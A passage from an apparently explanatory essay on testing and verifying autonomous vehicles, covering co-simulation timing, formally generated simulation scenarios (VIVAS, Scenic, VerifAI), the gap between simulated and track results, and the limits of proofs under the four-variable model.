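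The orchestrator also has to distinguish simulated time from wall-clock time. *Co-simulation* (Gomes, Thule and colleagues, 2017) gives the relation for real-time simulation as t = ατ, where t is simulated time, τ is wall-clock time and α is usually 1. Suppose one program reads a shared file every half second by the wall clock, while the vehicle simulator runs at four times real speed. The vehicle then drives for two simulated seconds between readings, which is 20 m at 10 m/s. If a human operator gives the commands, running faster than real time also leaves them less time to react than they would have in the field.

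### Crossing a zone without an event

Even with perfectly synchronised clocks, the controller knows the vehicle's position only at the moments of exchange. Suppose the vehicle drives at 10 m/s and the simulators exchange values every 0.5 s. It moves 5 m between exchanges. An exclusion zone 3 m wide lies across its road, from 11 m to 14 m:

| Simulated time | Position | In the zone? | Position sent to the SCR simulator |
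|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 10 m | No | 10 m |
| 1.1 s to 1.4 s | 11 m to 14 m | Yes | None |
| 1.5 s | 15 m | No | 15 m |

Let c be the condition "the vehicle is in the zone". In Heitmeyer's notation, the event @T(c) occurs only when c changes from false to true. Because c is false in both states the SCR simulator receives, the event does not occur, and a table row that should stop the vehicle on entry has no effect. The property "never in the zone with ordnance aboard" also holds in every state the simulator receives, so the user gets no warning.

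If the exchanges fall at random relative to the zone, they miss it in 40% of crossings, because the zone covers only 3 m of the 5 m between exchanges. Repeating a run that missed the zone from the same starting point doesn't help, since a deterministic simulation will miss it again.

Exchanging values more often helps, but no fixed interval catches every pass through the zone. An interval of less than 0.3 s is enough for this zone if the vehicle drives straight across it. But if the zone is a circle 3 m across and the vehicle passes 1 m from its centre, only about 2.2 m of the path lies inside, and a vehicle that clips the edge spends even less time there.

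Engineers can instead enlarge the zone used in the check. If the vehicle travels at most 5 m between exchanges, every point on its path, straight or curved, is within 2.5 m of a reported position. A check that adds 2.5 m to the zone on every side therefore can't miss an entry. It will also give false alarms when the vehicle passes close by, as the reduced model of the weapons panel could. With an exchange every 0.1 s, the margin shrinks to 0.5 m.

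If the vehicle is outside the zone at one exchange and inside at the next, the orchestrator can also search for the crossing by returning to the earlier state, running half the interval, and continuing to halve. Six halvings of 0.5 s locate the entry to within 8 milliseconds, or 8 cm at this speed. The simulator must be able to return to an earlier state, which Gomes and colleagues list as a possible requirement for simulators. The search would not start in the example above, because the vehicle is outside the zone at both exchanges.

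The simplest approach is often to have the vehicle simulator detect boundary crossings, because it already computes the motion in small steps. It can then report "entered" and "left" as events with their times. Someone has to specify which boundaries matter to the formal model and keep the description of the zone consistent between the simulator and the model.

### Late commands and simultaneous changes

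The coupling can also make a safe controller look dangerous. *MEbots* (2025) describes a connection between Webots, a robot simulator, and a virtual version of a robot's computer. One way to synchronise them is to delay each request to Webots by one time step. When the virtual computer keeps more precise time, the connector can instead align requests with a nearby Webots step.

A one-step delay is harmless if the step is a millisecond, but with steps of 0.5 s it can cause a crash. The vehicle from the braking rule moves at 10 m/s, accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 5 m/s². With a decision every 0.5 s that takes effect at once, it may accelerate if the obstacle is at least 17.35 m ahead. If each command instead reaches the vehicle one exchange late, the controller still allows acceleration at 17.35 m. Half a second later it commands braking, but the vehicle accelerates for another half second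 before the command arrives. By then the vehicle is travelling at 12 m/s with 6.35 m left, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

If the real vehicle has no such delay, this crash is an artefact of the simulation. If it has one, the error is real, and the engineer has to use T = 1 s in the rule, which raises the required distance to 25.4 m. The engineer therefore needs to know which delays belong to the vehicle and which come from the connection.

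Several monitored variables can also change between two exchanges. The SCR model of 1996 assumes that only one changes at each step, so the connection has to put simultaneous changes in some order. Suppose the operator recalls the ordnance vehicle and a shell comes aboard within the same half second. If the SCR simulator receives the shell input first, the vehicle goes into Carrying and takes the shell to the pit. If it receives the recall first, the original tables send the vehicle home with the shell. The order might depend only on which line comes first in a shared file. A careful tester would run both orders, because either could happen in the field.

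### A standard interface

The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI) standardises much of this kind of connection by defining how simulation tools exchange data and work together. A supplier can package a model and the program that runs it as a *functional mock-up unit*, so a brake company could supply one to a vehicle manufacturer without revealing its design. In their 2017 survey, Gomes and colleagues counted 15 tools that had passed the standard's cross-checks by December 2016. They also found that the average published co-simulation joined only two simulators, as NRL's did.

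The standard's designers originally intended it for continuous systems, but Gomes and colleagues write that others have "used (or abused)" it for systems that mix continuous and discrete behaviour. Researchers have proposed extensions such as steps of zero duration, which let a controller change state without the vehicle moving.

An engineer could avoid the coupling by describing the controller and the motion in a single language, as Platzer and Quesel did for trains. Gomes and colleagues consider it impractical to find one language and one simulation algorithm that suit every field. But a single model helps verification greatly, because a prover can reason about all its runs. A packaged unit that hides its equations can only be run. Coupling a formal model to such a unit therefore allows testing but gives no guarantee for every case, even though one component has a formal meaning. Researchers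 have certified some orchestration algorithms as correct under stated assumptions, but the certification covers the exchange of values and not the vehicle's behaviour.

More frequent exchanges don't make the vehicle model more realistic either. Gomes and colleagues distinguish a simulator's *accuracy*, how closely its results match the solution of the model's equations, from the model's *validity*, how closely those equations match the real system. If the vehicle model assumes dry roads, a simulator can compute the stopping distance to the millimetre and still give the wrong distance for a wet road.

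Some recent work on robots has handled the formal and physical sides separately. MEbots has a detailed physical world but couples it to simulated hardware and software instead of a formal model. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) uses RoboChart, a notation for robot software. In it, engineers draw state machines with a formal meaning, and a tool passes them to model checkers. The physical robot appears only as a "platform", a list of the functions it provides to the controllers. This keeps the model small enough to check, but the list isn't enough to determine whether "move" gets the robot out of the way in time. Other projects apply model checking to robots that run on ROS 2, a widely used software framework. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) does this for a group of robots, and *AS2FM* (2025)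 uses statistical model checking, which estimates how likely a property is to hold from many random runs of a model.

### Using a flight simulation to build a formal model

The two kinds of model can be run at different times. *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2016) used simulated flights to obtain numbers for a formal model, then compared the formal model's results with the simulator's.

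The vehicle is a four-rotor drone that searches a 4 by 7 metre laboratory for coloured objects, picks them up and takes them to a drop site. The continuous-time model includes the drone's motion, camera, battery and flight controller. A state machine switches the drone between modes such as Search, Grasp and Transport. The rotors and the grasping mechanism can fail at random.

The formal model is much simpler. It divides the floor into squares, ignores height, and moves the drone one square per second while it searches. Small simulations supplied figures for each action. For instance, the chance of a rotor failure in one second is p = 0.00018, so an action that takes t seconds has a failure probability of 1 − (1 − p)ᵗ. Grasping took 0.01 s in simulation, but the formal model counts time in whole seconds, so it allows grasping to take either 0 or 1 second without specifying which.

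PRISM, a model checker for systems with probabilities, then finds the lowest and highest probability of success over every way of making such open choices. If the formal model allows everything the detailed one can do, the true value must lie between these bounds. Ireland and colleagues compared the bounds with 2,000 simulated missions, for which they fixed the starting point and drop site and used two objects:

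| Quantity | Simulated missions | PRISM's bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Missions that succeed | 87.5% | 66.1% to 89.1% |
| Missions with a rotor failure | 3.35% | 1.8% to 4.1% |
| Average mission time | 137.2 s | 101.3 s to 223.7 s |

All three simulation results lie within the bounds, but the bounds are wide. Ireland and colleagues suggest that the treatment of time may be partly responsible, because an action that can take 0 seconds can happen repeatedly without lengthening the mission.

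Such wide bounds can hide mistakes. The simulation's stated rate of rotor failure is 1% per minute. Over an average mission of 137.2 s, that should produce a failure in about 2.3% of missions, or 46 out of 2,000. The reported figure is 3.35%, or 67 missions, which is more than chance would easily explain. There may be a simple reason, such as how the researchers calculated the average time. But both percentages lie within PRISM's bounds, so the comparison couldn't have revealed the difference.

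The agreement also isn't independent confirmation, because the formal model's numbers came from the same simulations. A feature missing from the flight model will usually be missing from the formal model too. For example, picking up a 0.4 kg object doesn't affect how the simulated 1.51 kg drone flies. The simulated drone also detects faults instantly, and its camera never lags.

The simulations were more clearly useful for finding gaps in the drone's state machine. Early runs produced events that the designers hadn't planned for, so they added modes such as "Reacquire target". Later runs showed that an object could start out inside the drop zone, where the drone ignores it. The drone would deliver the other objects, search the rest of the room and treat the mission as failed, although every object was in the drop zone. The camera could also miss an object in a corner of the room. These gaps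 depend on where things are and what the camera can see, so they are better evidence that physical simulation is useful than NRL's loaded vehicle is.

Ireland and colleagues left a formal proof of the connection between the two models to future work. Without that proof, PRISM's bounds are certain only for the simplified drone. They also planned to fly the mission in the real laboratory, where they expected to find further gaps in the state machine.

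## Can formal methods choose what a simulator should test?

Ireland and colleagues used simulated flights to obtain numbers for a formal model. Engineers can also work in the opposite direction, using formal methods to choose which situations to simulate and then to judge the runs. The simulator runs the vehicle's real driving software, including its neural networks, so nobody has to describe mathematically how a network interprets a camera image.

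Choosing what to simulate matters because simulation is slow. In one highway study, less than two minutes of simulated driving took 5 to 10 minutes on average, so nobody could run every combination of traffic, weather and timing. That study used VIVAS, in which a model checker computes how to produce each traffic situation on a list. With Scenic and VerifAI, an engineer describes one kind of situation, specifies its details as probability distributions, and runs a program that searches the possible variations for failures.

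### Turning a counterexample into a test

The European Space Agency funded VIVAS, which its developers first applied to space systems that use AI for resource prediction and opportunistic science. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2025) adapts it to highway driving in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator.

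They started with an abstract model of three cars on a three-lane highway, which moves in steps of one second. The car under test stays in the middle lane, aims for 5 m/s and brakes to avoid collisions. The other two may accelerate, brake and change lanes freely within limits on speed and acceleration, but they may not crash into another car. The model is also crude in that it treats cars as points, gives lanes no width, and assumes the test car always knows where the others are.

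A 3 × 3 grid of cells surrounds the test car, and each other car can be in any of the eight outer cells. The positions of the cells ahead depend on the test car's braking distance. At 5 m/s, with a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², that distance is 2.7 m, and the front-left cell covers the left lane from 9.7 m to 23.7 m ahead.

An abstract scenario consists of two successive arrangements of the other cars. Each of the two cars can be in any of eight cells at each of two moments, so there are 8⁴ = 4,096 possible scenarios. Goyal and colleagues chose 144, partly by leaving out symmetrical ones. These 144 scenarios are their *coverage criterion*, the list of situations that the tests have to include.

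To generate a scenario, VIVAS asks the model checker to prove that it can never happen. If p is the first arrangement and q the second, the property is

¬◇(p ∧ ○◇q),

where ◇ means "at some point" and ○ means "from the next step on". If the scenario is possible, the property is false, and the model checker returns a counterexample. Engineers usually read a counterexample as a fault in the design, but here it is a second-by-second plan of the speeds and lane changes that produce the scenario. The checker found 142 of the 144 plans within its limit of 1,000 seconds each, and the last two within 1,300 seconds.

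### Twelve simulations for each scenario

VIVAS translates the other cars' part of the plan into commands for CARLA, such as "drive 2.6 m at 3 m/s" or "change to the left lane". The test car gets only a route, and its own software decides how to drive.

Each plan leaves details open, so VIVAS runs it in four kinds of weather and from three starting positions, with the other cars 4 m behind the test car, level with it or 4 m ahead. That makes 1,728 runs for each driving system. Goyal and colleagues tested four systems from the top six of a public CARLA leaderboard. All four use machine learning for perception and planning.

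A *runtime monitor*, a program that checks a run against a formal property, then evaluates each recorded run. The two properties are that the test car never hits a car in front of it and that it reaches a goal 200 m ahead. The monitor also checks whether the two arrangements occurred in the right order, which gives four possible outcomes:

| | Property holds | Property fails |
|---|---|---|
| Run follows the scenario | The test passes | The software fails in a situation on the list |
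| Run departs from the scenario | The software copes with an unplanned situation | The software fails in an unplanned situation |

Either outcome in the bottom row may mean that the abstract model needs refining. Only runs in the top row count towards coverage.

| Driving system | Runs that followed their scenario (of 1,728) | Scenarios covered at least once (of 144) | Runs with a front crash | Crashes in runs that followed their scenario | Runs that missed the goal |
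|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 816 | 90 | 253 | 81 | 229 |
| TF++ WP Ensemble | 610 | 86 | 228 | 85 | 230 |
| TCP | 235 | 64 | 19 | 1 | 1,020 |
| LAV | 231 | 35 | 222 | 18 | 743 |

Two of these published totals don't match the detailed results, which add up to 82 instead of 81 for Interfuser and 1,071 instead of 1,020 for TCP. The differences don't affect the comparison.

TCP stopped whenever another car approached in a neighbouring lane, and it missed the goal in most of its runs. It looks safest if only crashes count, so without the second property, a car could have scored well in the tests by not driving.

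In one crash, at night in the rain, both other cars cut in front of Interfuser. It had detected one of them correctly, but it was still accelerating when the other was already in its lane, and it braked only after the collision. The same scenario caused no crash in the other three kinds of weather, so a tester who ran each scenario once could easily have missed the crash.

The property counts any collision with a car in front, even if that car cut in too closely for anyone to stop, so some of the crashes may not be the software's fault.

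### When the simulator and the abstract model disagree

Only 27% of the 6,912 runs followed their scenario. Goyal and colleagues give two main reasons. First, the abstract model assumes that the test car drives at a constant speed, but its speed in the runs varied by about 1 m/s around that value, so the other cars, which drove fixed distances, often ended up in the wrong cell. Second, cars in CARLA accelerated at up to 12 m/s² and braked at up to 15 m/s², whereas the abstract model allows only 5.6 and 4.6 m/s², limits that the researchers "eyeballed" from the literature. Some of the other cars hit each other while changing lanes.

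About three quarters of the 722 crashes happened in runs that departed from their scenario. Some of those runs may have departed because of the crash, since a collision can prevent the second arrangement from occurring. VIVAS excludes such runs from the coverage figures but still reports them. Developers should examine them, because the driving software hit a car even though the run didn't follow its scenario.

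The number of crashes depended heavily on the starting positions. For TF++ WP Ensemble, 195 of the 228 crashes occurred when the other cars started 4 m behind. The abstract scenarios don't distinguish between starting positions, so running each scenario once, with all the cars starting level, could have achieved good coverage but missed most of these crashes.

Weather in the CARLA simulator changes the camera images but not the other sensors' readings or the tyres' grip. The runs in heavy rain therefore test whether the software can interpret camera images in those conditions, but not whether the car can stop on a wet road.

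### Describing a distribution of scenes

Scenic is a programming language for describing a vehicle's surroundings. A Scenic program defines a probability distribution over scenes. For example, a program for bumper-to-bumper traffic might specify a distribution for the gap between cars and pick the location at random from a city's three-lane roads. Each sample from the program is a concrete scene that a simulator can run.

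Engineers can add hard constraints to a Scenic program, which every scene must satisfy, and soft constraints, which must hold only with a given probability. *VAST* (2026) tests Autoware, an open-source driving system, with Scenic rather than the industry standard, OpenSCENARIO, because distributions and constraints are central to Scenic's design. According to *ScenicRules* (2026), Scenic works with several driving simulators, including CARLA, and can test a single component or a complete driving system.

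The VerifAI toolkit takes scenes from a Scenic program, runs them in a simulator, and checks each run against a property. Its search methods range from random sampling to optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next scene. Searching for a run that violates the property is called *falsification*.

### How close was the run to failing?

A search that uses only pass or fail results has little to guide it until it finds its first failure. VerifAI can instead use the *quantitative satisfaction* of a property, a score that is positive if the run satisfies the property and negative if it violates it. The size of the score shows how strongly the run satisfies or violates the property.

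Suppose the property is that the distance d to a pedestrian is always above 5 m. The score is the smallest distance in the run minus 5:

ρ = min over t of (d(t) − 5).

Here are two runs with one measurement per second:

| Run | Distances (m) | Smallest distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 12, 6.2, 9, 15 | 6.2 m | 1.2 |
| B | 20, 11, 4.1, 8, 14 | 4.1 m | −0.9 |

Run A satisfies the property and would still satisfy it if every distance were 1 m shorter, but run B violates it. If the pedestrian started walking half a second later in A than in B, an optimizer would next try starting times close to B's, where it may find worse runs.

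Other properties follow similar rules. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest. "And" takes the smaller of two scores, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

The rule for "and" can distort a search. Suppose the car must also eventually come within 1 m of its goal. If it stops safely 30 m short, that part of the property scores 1 − 30 = −29. If it reaches the goal but runs over the pedestrian, its smallest distance from the pedestrian is zero and the score is −5. An optimizer would rank the cautious stop as the much worse failure. Engineers therefore have to scale the parts sensibly or search for each kind of failure separately.

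### From simulation to a test track

A failure in a simulator is useful only if it is related to what the real car does. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) tested this relationship with a full-size car. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the car ran a January 2019 version of the Apollo driving software, but few later studies have compared simulation with a real car so directly.

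The researchers built a detailed digital copy of part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In their scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses the road, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program varied when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before stopping, and how long they hesitate.

The property was that the distance between the car and the pedestrian always stays above 2.5 m. The researchers measured from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 m behind its front bumper, so this leaves a margin of only 0.4 m in front of the bumper. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations with random samples from the program, and about 2% violated the property.

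The researchers plotted the scores and picked seven cases to test on the track. Two had failed in simulation, three were marginal (they had passed but lay close to failures on the plot), and two were safe cases surrounded by other safe ones. Other failures, in a part of the plot where the pedestrian started late, were harder to reproduce with the track equipment.

On the track, a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road. The equipment couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. It took about eight people half a day to set everything up, and another half day to do around 25 runs. The paper reports 23:

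| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5, including a collision |
| Marginally safe | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Unsafe simulation results therefore carried over to the track in 5 of 8 runs (62.5%), and safe results in 14 of 15 (93.3%). If simulation and track results were unrelated and the runs were independent, a split at least this favourable would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulations were useful for choosing tests.

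They were much less useful for showing that a case was safe. Even if the five clearly safe runs were independent, seeing no failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Results also varied a lot between runs of the same case. In one marginal case, the smallest distance was 4.78 m in simulation but ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m on the track.

The one marginal run that failed shows why the researchers were right to look at neighbouring cases. In simulation, the car stayed at least 5.85 m from the pedestrian, further than in one of the two clearly safe cases, but on the track it came within 1.94 m. Nearby failures indicated the risk, even though the run's own simulation score did not.

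Fremont and colleagues replayed the six unsafe track runs in Apollo's visualization tool. They attributed four to planning, because the software kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. In another, the software wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, the software failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second.

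They also re-ran four of the track tests in simulation, using the timings recorded on the track. The paths looked similar but differed by 5 to 11 metres or seconds at their worst points. The researchers concluded that the simulator wasn't accurate enough to give guarantees about the real car. The study also had no comparison group, so we don't know whether a track engineer picking seven cases by hand would have found fewer failures or just as many.

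### What later studies found

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) made a similar comparison with a small model car on indoor tracks. One driving system used a neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. The other detected obstacles with a depth sensor and planned a path around them.

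They also tried two ways of mixing simulation with reality. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, the real car moves but receives simulated sensor data. In *mixed reality*, it receives real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table gives the share of runs that failed:

| Driving system and track | Real | Simulation | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
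| Depth-sensor system, same track | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

When the obstacles stood on straight stretches of the first track instead, neither system failed in any setting. In the harder tests, simulation made the camera network look worse than it was on one track and better than it was on another. A larger safety margin can't correct both kinds of error, because it would catch some missed failures but add false alarms.

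When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave the depth-sensor system the true positions of the obstacles, it stopped failing on the real track. The gap between simulated and real results therefore came from perception, which the simulator had made too easy. The researchers made only a few runs, with a car much simpler than a road vehicle, and they acknowledge that their simulator's simple graphics may have widened the gap.

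Engineers in industry seem to have had similar experiences. Participants interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning or control but unsuitable for testing perception. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) is more encouraging. It reports 89% agreement between simulated and real scenes for 53 pairs of images, but the images show the inside of a car, and nothing in the test depends on how the car moves.

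*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to help choose low-risk conditions for testing a real vehicle in manoeuvres such as the J-turn, where a reversing car spins round to drive forwards. The real vehicle reached 5.6 m/s, compared with 12.8 m/s in simulation. Within the same manoeuvre, geometric measurements carried over directly from simulation to the real vehicle, but rates of turning did so only after the researchers corrected for speed.

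Another approach is to compare simulators with each other. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) treats a failure as real if it occurs in all three of its simulators. This filters out failures caused by the quirks of a single simulator, but it doesn't help with anything that all three leave out, such as poor grip on a wet road.

There is still little direct evidence on how often simulated and real tests give the same verdict. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality. Only eight reported a pass/fail or disengagement rate. Many more compared sensor data, which is easier, but a more realistic image may make no difference to how the car drives. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired tests in simulation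 and reality, with full counts of missed failures and false alarms.

### How much of a first model do they need?

VIVAS still needs an initial formal model. Somebody has to write down how cars move, how they change lanes and roughly how the test car behaves. But this model can be much rougher than one for a proof. The monitor doesn't use the model of the test car, so an error in that model makes the tests less relevant but doesn't turn a crash into a pass. For example, the test car never leaves its lane in the model, but LAV made unexpected lane changes at the start of its runs, which resulted in low coverage.

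Scenic needs a model of the environment but not of the controller. For the pedestrian study, a short program was enough. The people who wrote it had to decide beforehand that a hesitating pedestrian was worth testing, and VerifAI could only vary the details of that scenario.

According to Goyal and colleagues, the main difference between the designs is that in Scenic, an engineer writes each kind of scenario by hand and the tool samples its parameters, whereas VIVAS generates many different sequences of events from one model. The approaches could work well together, with VIVAS choosing the order of events and a search like VerifAI's varying speeds, distances and weather within each sequence. Goyal and colleagues have built a prototype that connects VIVAS to Scenic, but its test car has no AI.

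As with scenario synthesis, neither design can produce anything that nobody put into the model or the program, such as a cyclist.

### When the search finds nothing

A violation is solid evidence that the software can fail in the simulator. Developers still need to check the failure against reality, but they have a recorded run to replay and investigate. The absence of a violation is much harder to interpret.

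Full coverage in VIVAS would mean that each of the 144 scenarios had occurred at least once. The software could still be unsafe in some of them, because each scenario contains infinitely many combinations of speeds and distances. The 144 are also only 3.5% of the 4,096 scenarios possible in a very simple model. Coverage is still useful for finding situations that a test suite has never included, such as a car cutting in from the right.

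A falsification search that finds no failure proves even less by itself, because it may not have tried the cases that fail. If the software fails in 0.1% of the cases that a program describes, a thousand random samples would miss every failure 37% of the time. An optimizer may do better if the score falls gradually as a failure gets closer. That may not help if a neural network detects the pedestrian reliably except in a narrow range of lighting, because the score then stays high right up to the cases where the car fails to brake.

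Engineers could draw a stronger conclusion if they knew a limit on how quickly the score can change. If starting the pedestrian 0.1 s later never changed the score by more than 0.1, a run with a score of 1.2 would show that the score stays above zero for every starting time less than 1.2 s away. But they would have to prove that limit for the driving software, which is difficult if the software can switch abruptly from yielding to overtaking. In the 2020 study, even identical simulations gave different paths.

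Random sampling does support a statistical claim. By the 3/n rule, 1,294 simulations without a failure would have put the failure rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence. That bound would apply only to the simulator and the program's distribution, which makes every starting time in the chosen range equally likely. Real pedestrians' starting times aren't distributed that way. The bound also assumes independent samples, so it doesn't apply when an optimizer uses earlier results to choose the next case.

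In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues write that the open questions for scenario-based testing include when to stop and how to estimate the remaining risk. They also find that neither scenario-based testing nor counting miles is always better. Newer work aiming at probabilistic claims includes *ScenicProver* (2025) and *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications* (2026). Better statistics can reduce the uncertainty from running too few simulations. But as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review, repeating a simulation doesn't remove errors in its model of the world.

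## How far does the guarantee reach beyond the model?

A proof that the modelled ordnance vehicle never enters the base loaded does not guarantee the same for the real vehicle. The real vehicle also has a load sensor, a program and a motor, and it works in a muddy field. A problem with any of these can result in the vehicle entering the base loaded, even though the proof about the model is correct.

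### Where the chain can break

SCR rests on the *four-variable model* of Parnas and Madey, which shows what has to hold for a proof about requirements to apply to a machine. Besides the monitored and controlled variables, as Heitmeyer and colleagues explain, it has *input data items*, the values that the sensors deliver to the software, and *output data items*, the values that the software sends to devices such as motors. Five relations connect the four kinds of variable. Apart from NAT (the natural constraints) and REQ (the required behaviour), they are:

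- IN connects the monitored quantities to the sensor readings.
- SOFT connects the sensor readings to the software's commands.
- OUT connects the commands to the controlled quantities.

Let m, i, o and c stand for the monitored, input, output and controlled values. The machine meets its requirements if, for all values,

NAT(m, c) ∧ IN(m, i) ∧ SOFT(i, o) ∧ OUT(o, c) ⇒ REQ(m, c).

Each relation can differ from the real world in its own way:

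| What goes wrong | Relation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The property isn't what people wanted | REQ | The vehicle drops its shell at the gate and drives into the base empty |
| The surroundings violate an assumption | NAT | Somebody loads a shell onto the vehicle inside the base |
| A sensor misreports | IN | The load sensor reads zero with a shell on the deck |
| The code departs from the model | SOFT | A programmer forgets that unloading counts only at the pit |
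| A device disobeys | OUT | The motor keeps running after the software turns it off |

NRL's proofs about requirements concern REQ and NAT, while the proof of the seL4 kernel's code concerns SOFT. A team could have both kinds of proof and still know nothing about its sensors. The seL4 proof does at least make its assumptions about hardware and configuration explicit, and *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* points out that this lets developers concentrate on testing them.

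A proof can allow for sensor error if the error has a known limit. The safety injection system has three pressure sensors. Suppose each is accurate to within 10 units and the system must inject coolant whenever the true pressure is below 900. If the software waits for a reading below 900, it can miss a true pressure of 895 that reads as 905. With a threshold of 910, it always injects coolant when it must, but it sometimes also does so at a true pressure of almost 920. The engineers have to decide whether REQ should permit that.

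If the software uses the middle of the three readings, the limit of 10 units still holds when any one sensor fails, because the middle reading can't lie outside the range of the two good ones. It doesn't hold when a frozen pipe affects two sensors at once.

### Sixteen bugs around the proofs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three programs that already had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar each keep copies of data consistent across several servers. The researchers read the code, tested it with lost and duplicated messages and failed disk operations, and found 16 bugs:

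| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one |
| Verification tools | 3 | An interrupted check could report a wrong program as correct |
| Specification | 2 | A test checked something that the program had already established, so it always passed |
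| Verified protocols | 0 | |

They specifically searched for bugs in the protocols, in an effort lasting more than eight months, and found none. Even mature unverified systems of this kind have many such bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented them. But nine of the 11 bugs in the shim layer could crash or hang a server, and preventing outages is much of the reason for having several servers.

Most of these bugs came from false assumptions about things outside the proof. Chapar's algorithms assume a reliable network, but its servers sent messages that the network may lose or deliver twice, so a duplicated old update could overwrite a newer one. In the four-variable model, this false assumption is an error in NAT. One of Verdi's crashes even happened inside code generated from the verified program. When a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, a function ran out of memory,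 and the proof hadn't covered memory use.

The other specification bug shows how a proof can succeed when the specified property is too weak. IronFleet's code recognises a repeated request and carries it out only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification because the specification didn't require it. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known this and that their definition of correctness didn't include the feature, and they added a comment to the code saying so. A user who relied on the word "verified" could still have wrongly assumed that the proof covered repeated requests.

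Breaking a program on purpose is an easy way to test a specification, and Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that does it automatically. The same method works on the ordnance vehicle. If an engineer deletes the rule that stops the vehicle when somebody comes close, the property "never in the base with ordnance aboard" still holds, so the engineer learns that nothing in the specification protects bystanders. But the method can't reveal that a rule is missing if nobody put it in the code.

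The researchers' full set of testing tools detects 13 of the 16 bugs, mostly by testing a few hundred lines of code at the boundary of the verified part. Three research prototypes are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that they may have missed bugs. I expect the boundary to be a larger problem for a vehicle, because every sensor and motor needs its own driver and calibration.

Many products don't get this far because their developers verify a design and then write the code by hand. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* argues that such code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions, even when the design has been proved correct. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it is consistent with the gaps SysMoBench measured between TLA+ models and real code.

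### One description for the checker and the monitor

Nobody can test every assumption in advance, so engineers usually check them while the machine is running. In *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) generate both the environment for a model checker and a runtime monitor from a single description.

Ferrando and colleagues use the example of a cruise control program that receives four yes-or-no facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. The model checker runs the actual program, so only the environment needs a model. The most cautious model allows all 16 combinations of the four facts at every step. They then assume that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which leaves 10 combinations.

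The property is that, once the car has believed conditions to be safe, it always eventually believes so again or brakes. The check covered 4,906 states and took about half an hour with the cautious model, compared with 1,677 states and just over eight minutes with the two assumptions.

The researchers wrote the assumptions as a *trace expression*, a formula that describes which sequences of events can occur. While the car is driving, the monitor uses this formula after each event to work out which events may come next, and it reports an error if something else happens.

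To see what happens when an assumption is false, the researchers changed the program so that it no longer overrides the driver. The property now fails in the cautious model, because a driver who keeps accelerating can prevent the car from ever braking, though it still holds under the two assumptions. In a driving simulator, they could make the car crash by accelerating when it wasn't safe, and the monitor reported the violation as it happened.

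The developer is then supposed to revise the description and run the model checker again. Here the proof will fail, because the property isn't true without the false assumption. Somebody has to decide whether a car may override its driver, which is a question about REQ that can't be settled by monitoring. The loop is still useful because it lets developers discover the question during testing instead of after an accident.

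Ferrando and colleagues haven't proved that the generated environment behaves exactly as the formula describes, and leave the proof to future work. They also note that some violations are harmless. For example, pressing both pedals breaks an assumption but may not endanger anyone.

A more serious limit is that the monitor receives the same four facts as the program. If the sensors report "safe" when a lorry is stopped ahead, every event looks normal and no alarm sounds. A monitor of this kind can detect some errors in NAT, but it observes the monitored quantities only through IN. To catch a load sensor stuck at zero, it needs a second source of information, such as a measurement showing that the motor is working too hard for an empty vehicle.

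### After the alarm

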